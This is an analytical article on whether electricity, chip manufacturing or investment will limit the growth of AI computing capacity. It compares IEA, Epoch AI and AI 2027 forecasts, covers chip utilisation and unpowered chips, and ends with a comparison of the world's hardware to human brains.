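
Asianet Newsable reports that the IEA's World Energy Outlook 2026 found that planned data centres in Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas would need far more power than the peak demand their grids can support. In Britain, 140 proposed sites could need 50 GW, about 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

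These totals overstate the problem. The IEA says that companies won't build all of these sites, and that some requests to connect may be speculative. Developers who don't know where they will get power first have good reason to apply in several places. But even if only a quarter of the Texan requests were real, they would add two-thirds to the state's record peak demand.

Power can run short locally even though all the world's computers at full speed would need about 9% of the world's electricity, because data centres are concentrated in a few places. Of 21 very large AI sites in the United States that the IEA studied, 19 are within 65 kilometres of the centre of a city of at least 100,000 people. Once complete, many of them will draw far more power than the nearby city.

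### Bringing your own power station

Some companies avoid the queue by generating their own electricity, nearly always from natural gas. The largest data centre to do so yet, in Tennessee, started with more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines and scaled them back after it got a 150-megawatt grid connection.

A grid can draw on other power stations when one breaks down, but a site with its own turbines has to keep spares, because each turbine is available only 85% to 95% of the time. The IEA calculates that a site that needs 1 GW has to install 1.3 to 1.7 GW or more to be as reliable as a grid connection. With less reliable turbines, the electricity costs about $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana pay as little as $60 for grid power.

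The high price of power is unlikely to stop AI companies. At $200 per megawatt-hour, running 1 kilowatt for a year costs about $1,750, or roughly 4% of what it costs to build and equip each kilowatt of an AI data centre.

The main problem with on-site power stations is time, because buyers also have to wait for turbines. Satellite images of 50 GW of planned on-site stations showed that 75% had not started construction by February 2026, and only about 5% were complete. The IEA doubts that building one is necessarily quicker than waiting for a grid connection.

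### Using less at the busiest hours

Grids need enough capacity for the few busiest hours of the year, such as very hot afternoons or very cold evenings, and have power to spare most of the time. A data centre that agreed to cut its use in those hours could connect without needing as many new power stations. The IEA suggests that grid operators offer faster connections to customers who agree to do this. More than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting in queues worldwide, including solar farms, batteries and data centres. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, up to 1,600 GW of these could join existing grids soon if operators used better grid technology and more flexible rules.

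If a site cut its power by a quarter for 100 hours a year, and this cut its computing by a third during those hours, it would lose less than 0.4% of its computing over the year.

Power caps alone couldn't deliver a cut that large, because operators like Meta have already made the reductions that slow chips least. In Meta's simulations, lowering a chip's power from 1,200 to 1,000 watts reduced its speed by 5%, and lowering it from 1,000 to 900 reduced it by another 7%. Operators would have to pause some jobs or switch to batteries. Training can pause and resume later, but users expect answers straight away, and their demand may peak at the same time as the grid's.

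### If everyone switched on at home

Home computers are more like Hilbert and López's internet subscribers, because nobody has planned for all of them to run at once. If the world's phones, PCs and consoles all ran at full speed, they would draw about 180 GW more than they do now, or about 5% of the world's average electricity generation.

The load would spread across billions of homes. A PC with a good graphics chip draws a few hundred watts, while an electric kettle draws 2,000 or more, so the wiring in houses and streets could carry the extra load. With some notice, the power stations on most grids could probably supply another 5% on a mild night. On the hottest or coldest day of the year, some grids would have to cut people off.

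Running every computer at full speed would only quadruple the power they draw. Oversubscription was far greater on the internet in 2007, when companies had promised about 200 times the traffic that their main lines carried.

### Chips waiting for power

In late 2025, the host of the Bg2 podcast asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about a prediction by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that the world would not have too many AI chips in the next two or three years. Nadella answered that his biggest problem was power. He said he might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and that this was his problem at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*. He lacked "shells", which Techzine's *Satya Nadella* explains as empty buildings with power and other infrastructure already in place.

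Nadella gave no numbers, so we can't tell from his remark how many chips were waiting. Ardestani and fellow Meta engineers agree with him about the cause, saying that power has overtaken chip supply as the main limit on AI. They note that the total capacity of US power stations grew by only 41 GW between 2023 and 2024, while OpenAI alone has announced plans for tens of gigawatts of computing.

Other evidence suggests that chips are scarce too. The IEA reports a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need, and expects it to last until at least late 2027. It says memory factories can make enough for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year until then. Companies have also kept buying AI chips despite the rise in memory prices, which they would be unlikely to do if most of their new chips were going into storage.

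At late-2024 rental prices, owners also lose about $1,400 a month on each H100 that has no power, nearly as much as a year's electricity for the chip costs. A company that expects its building to be late therefore has a strong reason to delay its chip order or rent space elsewhere.

Nobody has published a count of chips that are waiting for power. Epoch AI treated roughly 4 million H100-equivalents as sold but not yet running at the end of 2025, based on an assumed delay. Part of that delay is for shipping, installing and testing, which would take time even if power were plentiful.

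## What do idle and unpowered machines mean for compute forecasts?

Forecasts of AI computing mostly count chips, and they count a chip in a warehouse the same as a busy one. At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips probably did less than a fifth of the operations they were rated for. Running them as fully as is realistic would about double the computing they do, but that gain could happen only once, while the stock of chips more than doubles every year. Forecasters disagree more about how long that growth can last, and whether electricity, chip factories or money will slow it first.

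### From chips made to computing done

A chip adds to the world's usable computing only if it has power, is running, and reaches a good part of its rated speed:

usable computing power = chips made × rated speed × share with power × share of time running × share of rated speed achieved

At the end of 2025, the first two factors multiplied to about 4.0 × 10²² FLOPS in 8-bit operations, the rated speed of 20 million H100-equivalents. The estimates are that 80% of chips had power, and that those chips ran 57% of the time at 40% of their rated speed. Multiplying by all three percentages gives about 7 × 10²¹ FLOPS, or 18% of the rating.

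Most forecasters model the first two factors and fix or ignore the others:

| Forecast | Chips and their speed | Share with power | Time running | Share of rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | modelled from factory output and chip design | all, by assumption | not modelled | fixed at 40% |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | trend in the largest machines | all, by assumption | not modelled | fixed at 40% for training |
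| Epoch AI | trend in sales | delay of one or two quarters | not modelled | not modelled |

In the first two forecasts, the forecasters estimate how many chips there will be and multiply by the watts each needs. They calculate total power this way and do not treat it as a limit. The IEA instead forecasts electricity and does not convert it into operations.

Assuming a constant share of 40% doesn't distort a growth rate, because a constant cancels out, but the real share may be falling. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after using more of it for research in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Chips that answer requests reach a much smaller fraction of their rated speed than chips that train models. If the 18% fell to 12% over three years, the computing delivered by a stock of chips growing 2.6-fold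 a year would grow only about 2.3-fold a year.

The share with power depends on growth too. If every chip waits the same time between sale and use, the share running is 1 ÷ (yearly growth)^(delay in years):

| Yearly growth in chips sold | Delay of 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 74% | 55% | 30% |
| 2.6-fold | 79% | 62% | 38% |
| 1.8-fold | 86% | 75% | 56% |
| 1.25-fold | 95% | 89% | 80% |

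A large share of chips without power can therefore just mean that sales are growing fast. A constant delay between selling chips and running them doesn't slow the growth of running chips, but a lengthening one does. If the delay grew from one quarter to a year while sales kept growing 2.6-fold, the world would lose nine months of growth in running chips. The best evidence on the delay comes from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave put its installation time at about three months in May 2025 and, later that year, at a matter of weeks. But Nvidia may count a sale before the chip reaches the company that will run it, so the full delay is probably longer.

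### Slack runs out

The table below shows how much more computing the chips of late 2025 could have done. The middle column is a guess at what very good management could achieve. Google already allocates more than 95% of its chips' time to internal jobs, and Meta reached 43% of rated speed in its best training runs.

| Factor | End of 2025 | With very good management | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with power | 80% | 95% | 1.2 times |
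| Share of time running | 57% | 80% | 1.4 times |
| Share of rated speed achieved | 40% | 50% | 1.25 times |
| All three | 18% | 38% | 2.1 times |

At 2.6-fold annual growth, new chips provide the same 2.1-fold gain in about nine months. Even if every chip ran at its full rating all the time, which is impossible, the gain would be 5.5-fold, or 21 months of growth. If operators took three years to achieve the 2.1-fold gain, usable computing would grow 3.3-fold a year during that time and then return to 2.6-fold, so extrapolating from those three years would overestimate growth in the fourth.

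AI companies have several other reserves of this kind, including room to increase their share of the world's chips. AI 2027 expected the leading company's computing to grow 3.4-fold a year, with the world's stock growing 2.25-fold and the company's share of it growing 1.5-fold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. If their combined share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, it will reach about 80% within five years. Their growth must then slow to the world's rate.

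Training runs among the ten largest also lengthened 1.4-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, which let companies use more computing per model without a bigger machine. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the largest company-owned machines had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs needed, after allowing for 40% utilisation. Companies use most of that extra capacity for experiments and for serving users, but they could put more of it into one model.

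The largest reserve of computing capacity for AI was in the chip factories. Second Thoughts compares AI's rise to that of the World Wide Web, which spread quickly because people already had computers and phone lines. Similarly, chip factories were already a huge industry when ChatGPT came out. AI 2027 estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, used at most 3% of its most advanced production lines for them in 2023 and will use at most about 40% by 2027. AI companies could grow thirteenfold by taking over lines that had made phone and PC chips, but they can't do that again.

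### How much power would the growth need?

Growth in power is growth in computing divided by growth in efficiency. Epoch AI's trend from the start of 2026 had capacity growing 3.3-fold a year, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the leading machines did 1.34 times as many operations per watt each year. So power would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year. The table starts from the 30 GW that Epoch estimates for all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 and runs for three years:

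| Growth in computing | Growth in efficiency | Growth in power | Power, end of 2028 | H100-equivalents, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.34 | 2.5 | 450 GW | 720 million |
| 2.6 | 1.34 | 1.9 | 220 GW | 350 million |
| 2.6 | 1.40 | 1.9 | 190 GW | 350 million |
| 2.6 | 1.10 | 2.4 | 400 GW | 350 million |

The second row uses the growth rate for the year to mid-2026, which halves the answer compared with the older rate. The third row uses the 40% yearly gain from Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If a facility draws 2 times its chips' power instead of 2.5, every power figure falls by a fifth.

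The last row is closer to what happened in 2026. Between the end of 2025 and the end of September, the estimated stock went from 20 to 40 million H100-equivalents, and the power it would need at full load went from 30 to 58 GW. This estimate is rough because it treats all the new capacity as Nvidia's GB300. Efficiency hardly improved, because it rises in steps when a new chip arrives, and most of the chips sold in 2026 came from the same generation as those sold in 2025. OpenAI's efficiency, by contrast, rose about 40% during 2025 as it replaced older chips with Blackwells. Its power rose from 0.6 to 1.9 GW while its computing rose about 4.5-fold. A forecast that starts or ends in the middle of a chip generation can therefore be off by a year's efficiency gain.

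The IEA expects much less power to be available. Its World Energy Outlook 2026 puts the capacity of all data centres at 120 GW now and about 240 GW by 2030, with AI taking three-quarters of the increase, according to Tom's Hardware. The AI chips sold by September need 46 to 58 GW, depending on the overhead. Adding AI's 90 GW share of the increase gives about 140 GW for AI in 2030 and, if growth is even, about 100 GW at the end of 2028. That is less than half of the 220 GW in the table and less than a quarter of the 450 GW.

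Electricity use differs by even more. At a load factor of 70%, 220 GW of AI data centres would use about 1,350 TWh in 2028, whereas Asianet Newsable reports that the IEA expects all data centres together to use 1,000 TWh in 2030.

### Which assumption gives way?

Unpowered chips could pile up, but not for long. If the IEA is right about power and the 2.6-fold trend continues, more than half of all AI chips would lack electricity in 2028. Companies wouldn't keep buying chips they couldn't power, so the main effect of a power shortage would be slower chip sales.

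Efficiency could improve faster, but it would have to rise about 1.7-fold a year, against 1.34 to 1.4 on the long trend.

The IEA's forecast could be too low. The agency found that AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and it expects their use to triple by 2030, which is 25% a year. If their use kept growing by 50% a year, these data centres alone would use between 1,300 and 1,500 TWh in 2030. The IEA expects the growth rate to halve because of shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment.

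SemiAnalysis may be forecasting higher data centre power use than the IEA. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in the New York Times in 2026 that SemiAnalysis put data centres at 64 GW in 2025 and expects that figure to quadruple by the end of 2030, to about 256 GW. The article describes the 64 GW as electricity consumed, which would make the 2030 figure more than twice the average draw of 114 GW that the IEA forecasts. If SemiAnalysis meant capacity, the two forecasts are within 7% of each other.

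The growth rate is the figure most likely to fall short of the forecast, and spending gives a rough idea of by how much. Epoch AI says that investment in AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, and that the largest cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70% a year. If investment keeps growing at that rate, it will total about $5.6 trillion from 2026 to 2028. Satariano and colleagues cite industry estimates of $40 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, so the money would pay for 93 to 140 GW. Added to existing capacity, that makes 120 to 170 GW at the end of 2028, or about 200 to 270 million H100-equivalents if efficiency grows 1.34-fold a year. The stock would then grow 2.1- to 2.4-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold.

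This is close to the 200 million H100-equivalents that Satariano and colleagues attribute to Epoch AI for the end of 2028, though that figure seems to rest on an old starting point. They start from 20 million chips "today" and double the number every nine months. But 20 million was the total at the end of 2025, and by mid-2026 it was about 32 million. Doubling that every nine months gives 320 million by the end of 2028, so 200 million is plausible only if growth slows.

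### Power, chips or money?

People who expect power to limit the growth of computing capacity point out that it takes the longest to supply. PitchBook's *Q3 2025 launch report advanced computing*, written for investors, calls power generation the main limit on the industry's revenue growth through 2030. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* shows that delays grow with project size. A laboratory spending less than $30 million can rent chips almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a very large data centre or power plant takes two to three years.

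But upgrading a chip factory also takes about two years, and other forecasters expect the factories to limit growth first. AI 2027 named two bottlenecks for the period to 2027: advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory in a single unit, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast, expensive kind that AI chips need. It expected output of both to double each year, but divided that growth by 1.2 because each generation is harder to make, which leaves about 1.65-fold growth a year. After 2027 it expected the supply of silicon to cut growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold.

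That later limit comes mainly from the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip and take years to add in large numbers. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a scenario about Europe's place in AI, assumes that there will be about 700 of them by 2031. If they made only AI chips from 2026 onwards, they could produce enough for 780 to 870 GW. The forecast is 370 GW in 2031, of which about 340 GW would be new. AI would therefore need about two-fifths of what the machines could make, leaving the rest for phones, PCs and other products.

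*The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026) announces a report in which even Enverus, a company that sells energy data, treats growth in AI computing as a question of manufacturing output, which depends above all on new EUV machines.

The two sides disagree partly because chip production is a worldwide limit and power is a local one. Buyers everywhere compete for the same chips, but a company that can't get a power connection in Virginia can build in Texas or the Gulf. Europe 2031 argues on these grounds that building more data centres in Europe would hardly change the world total. Power would limit that total only if companies ran out of places to build.

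The rise in memory prices suggests that chips are a tighter limit than powered buildings for now, since a worldwide glut of unpowered chips would push memory prices down. The price of renting AI chips has also risen, by about 30%, but a shortage of either chips or powered buildings would raise it.

This could reverse after 2027. An earlier draft of the Europe 2031 forecast gives an updated estimate from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote AI 2027, of 300 GW of AI computing by 2030, down from 435 GW. Even the lower figure is more than the IEA expects for all the world's data centres combined. If the factories can supply that much, grids will become the limit, unless funding runs out first.

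Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* describes an economic model in which investment determines how fast computing capacity grows. It predicts that investment in computing could exceed 10% of the world's GDP, about 50 times the level when it was published, because investors expect enormous returns from automating work. Investment in 2026 is almost 1% of GDP. At 70% growth a year, it would take a little over four years to reach 10%.

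Investors may not support this. The IEA says data centre investment has become too large for companies to fund from their own balance sheets, so its pace now depends on what lenders and shareholders expect. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argued in 2025 that the trends in computing, investment, hardware and energy could all continue to 2030, and named investor sentiment as one of the most credible reasons they might not. By May 2026 Epoch was more doubtful about the years after 2030. It calculated that once the leading laboratories can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, quadrupling their computing each year would require more than doubling the world's AI investment each year.

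The world's computing capacity would keep growing even if spending stayed flat. If the world kept buying 50 million H100-equivalents a year, starting from a stock of 100 million, the stock would grow by 50% in the first year, 33% in the second and 25% in the third, and by more if chips improved.

### How did older forecasts do?

| Forecast | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, April 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents and 15 GW at the end of 2025 | about 20 million sold, needing 24–30 GW |
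| AI 2027, April 2025 | 40 million and 29 GW at the end of 2026 | about 40 million sold by the end of September, needing 46–58 GW |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025 | power of the largest site doubles every year | Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024 |
| IEA, April 2025 | 945 TWh for data centres in 2030 | the IEA's 2026 forecasts are 950 and 1,000 TWh |

AI 2027's chip forecast was close. Sales reached its figure for the end of 2026 about three months early. But it underestimated power, because it assumed that a data centre would need 750 watts per H100-equivalent in 2025 and 550 in 2027. Epoch estimates 1,500 watts for the stock at the end of 2025, or 1,200 with the lower overhead. AI 2027 forecast about 60 GW for the end of 2027, and the chips sold by September 2026 would already need nearly that much at full load.

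Another forecast started from too low a figure. A 2025 report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute put AI's power capacity in the United States at about 5 GW and said it could pass 50 GW by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. But the AI chips sold worldwide by mid-2025 needed about 19 GW. If 70% of them were in the United States and two quarters' worth weren't yet running, the American total was already about 8 GW. At the same 70% share, the American portion of chips sold by September 2026 would need 32 to 41 GW, so the country could pass 50 GW in 2027. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, drawn from the same work, projects that the largest single training runs will draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030.

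The IEA's forecast of data centre electricity demand in 2030 has changed least. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported it as 945 TWh. It has since risen by about 6%, even though the five largest technology companies expected to spend about 75% more in 2026 than in 2025. The IEA says bottlenecks have made the faster scenarios less likely in the short term. Its prediction for 2025 was right, but that is only weak evidence that its 2030 forecast will be.

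The oldest forecast, from AI Impacts, greatly underestimated growth in low-precision computing capacity. AI Impacts estimated that the world's capacity had grown by 0% to 25% a year between 2007 and 2015, and used 25% as its default for the future. Growing from its 2015 range to the rough 2026 total of 9.5 × 10²¹ FLOPS in 32-bit operations would take 19% to 44% a year. Reaching the 8-bit total of 1.1 × 10²³ would take 50% to 82%. The default is near the low end of the first range and far below the second, because AI Impacts could not have known that chip designers would put most of their effort into low-precision arithmetic.

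### What this does to forecasts of AI progress

Forecasting when AI will reach some level of ability usually requires a forecast of computing first. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will be able to do all of a leading company's coding, and then all of its research. It lists energy, chip production, investment and the supply of researchers among the things that could slow progress. It combines all of these limits into one series for the leading company's computing and another for its staff, with no separate variable for power.

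This keeps the model simple, but someone who thinks power grids will limit computing growth in 2028 has to redraw the whole series instead of changing one number. When the forecasters lowered their growth rates for computing and staff, the predicted date for an AI that could replace a company's coders became about a year later. As of the AI Futures Project's next major update in 2026, the forecasters had not revised the series since December, and one of them had become more optimistic about investment. The update also says that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Waits for grid connections are partly a matter of regulation, so it is unclear whether this assumption excludes them.

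The same update found that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. Global chip sales have kept up with the prediction, so a shortage of chips doesn't explain the gap.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links computing growth to AI progress more directly. It uses the research group METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the paper's model, the time horizon depends on the computing used for training multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. Companies also need computing for the experiments that find those algorithms, so the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to computing's growth rate. In November 2025, the paper used OpenAI's own spending forecasts to calculate that AI would reach a time horizon of one month in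 2033, four years later than if computing had kept growing at its old pace.

The proportional rule also implies that using idle capacity has a different effect from changing how fast computing grows. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months while computing grows 2.6-fold a year. If a shortage of power or chips cut that growth to 1.8-fold, the time horizon would double every six and a half months until the shortage ended. If growth stayed at 2.6-fold, a one-off doubling of utilisation would bring every later milestone forward by about nine months without changing the pace.

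### The world's computers in human brains

AI Impacts made its 2015 estimate partly to find out how many human minds the world's hardware could run. Published estimates of the human brain's computing capacity range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOPS, with a median of 10¹⁸. AI Impacts divided its estimate of the world's hardware, 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPS, by the median and got 200 to 1,500 brains. With the lowest brain estimate and the highest hardware estimate, it got 50 million.

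The same division for mid-2026 gives:

| Computing | FLOPS | Brains at 3 × 10¹³ | Brains at 10¹⁸ | Brains at 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hardware, 32-bit | 9.5 × 10²¹ | 320 million | 9,500 | 0.001 |
| All hardware, 8-bit | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.7 billion | 110,000 | 0.01 |
| AI chips only, 8-bit | 6.3 × 10²² | 2.1 billion | 63,000 | 0.006 |
| Computing actually done, 8-bit | 1.2 × 10²² | 400 million | 12,000 | 0.001 |

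Depending on the assumptions, the world's hardware could match the brains of nearly half the human population or a hundredth of one person's brain. Choosing between 32-bit and 8-bit operations changes the answer about twelvefold, and counting only the work the hardware does changes it about ninefold. The choice of brain estimate changes it by a factor of 300 billion, so even an exact count of the world's computers would hardly narrow the range.

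Estimates of the brain's computing power differ widely because researchers disagree about how much of what happens in a brain counts as computation. FLOPS also leave out memory speed, which may matter as much for running a mind as for running a language model.

AI 2027 counted AI workers instead of using brain estimates. It predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed. About 1 million H100-equivalents would then do as much thinking as 50 million people, which works out to roughly 4 × 10¹³ FLOPS per person, close to the lowest brain estimate. The prediction relies on better algorithms and on chips built for inference, so it isn't evidence of how brains work. But anyone who accepts the prediction should use the first column of brains in the table, not the median.

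The AI Futures Project considers trends in AI's measured abilities better evidence than comparisons with the brain, so it doesn't use the brain to estimate how much computing human-level AI needs. It still gives the brain-based method some credit. Kurzweil and the computer scientist Shane Legg used that method around 2000 to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s. A much more detailed version by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 gave a median of 2050.
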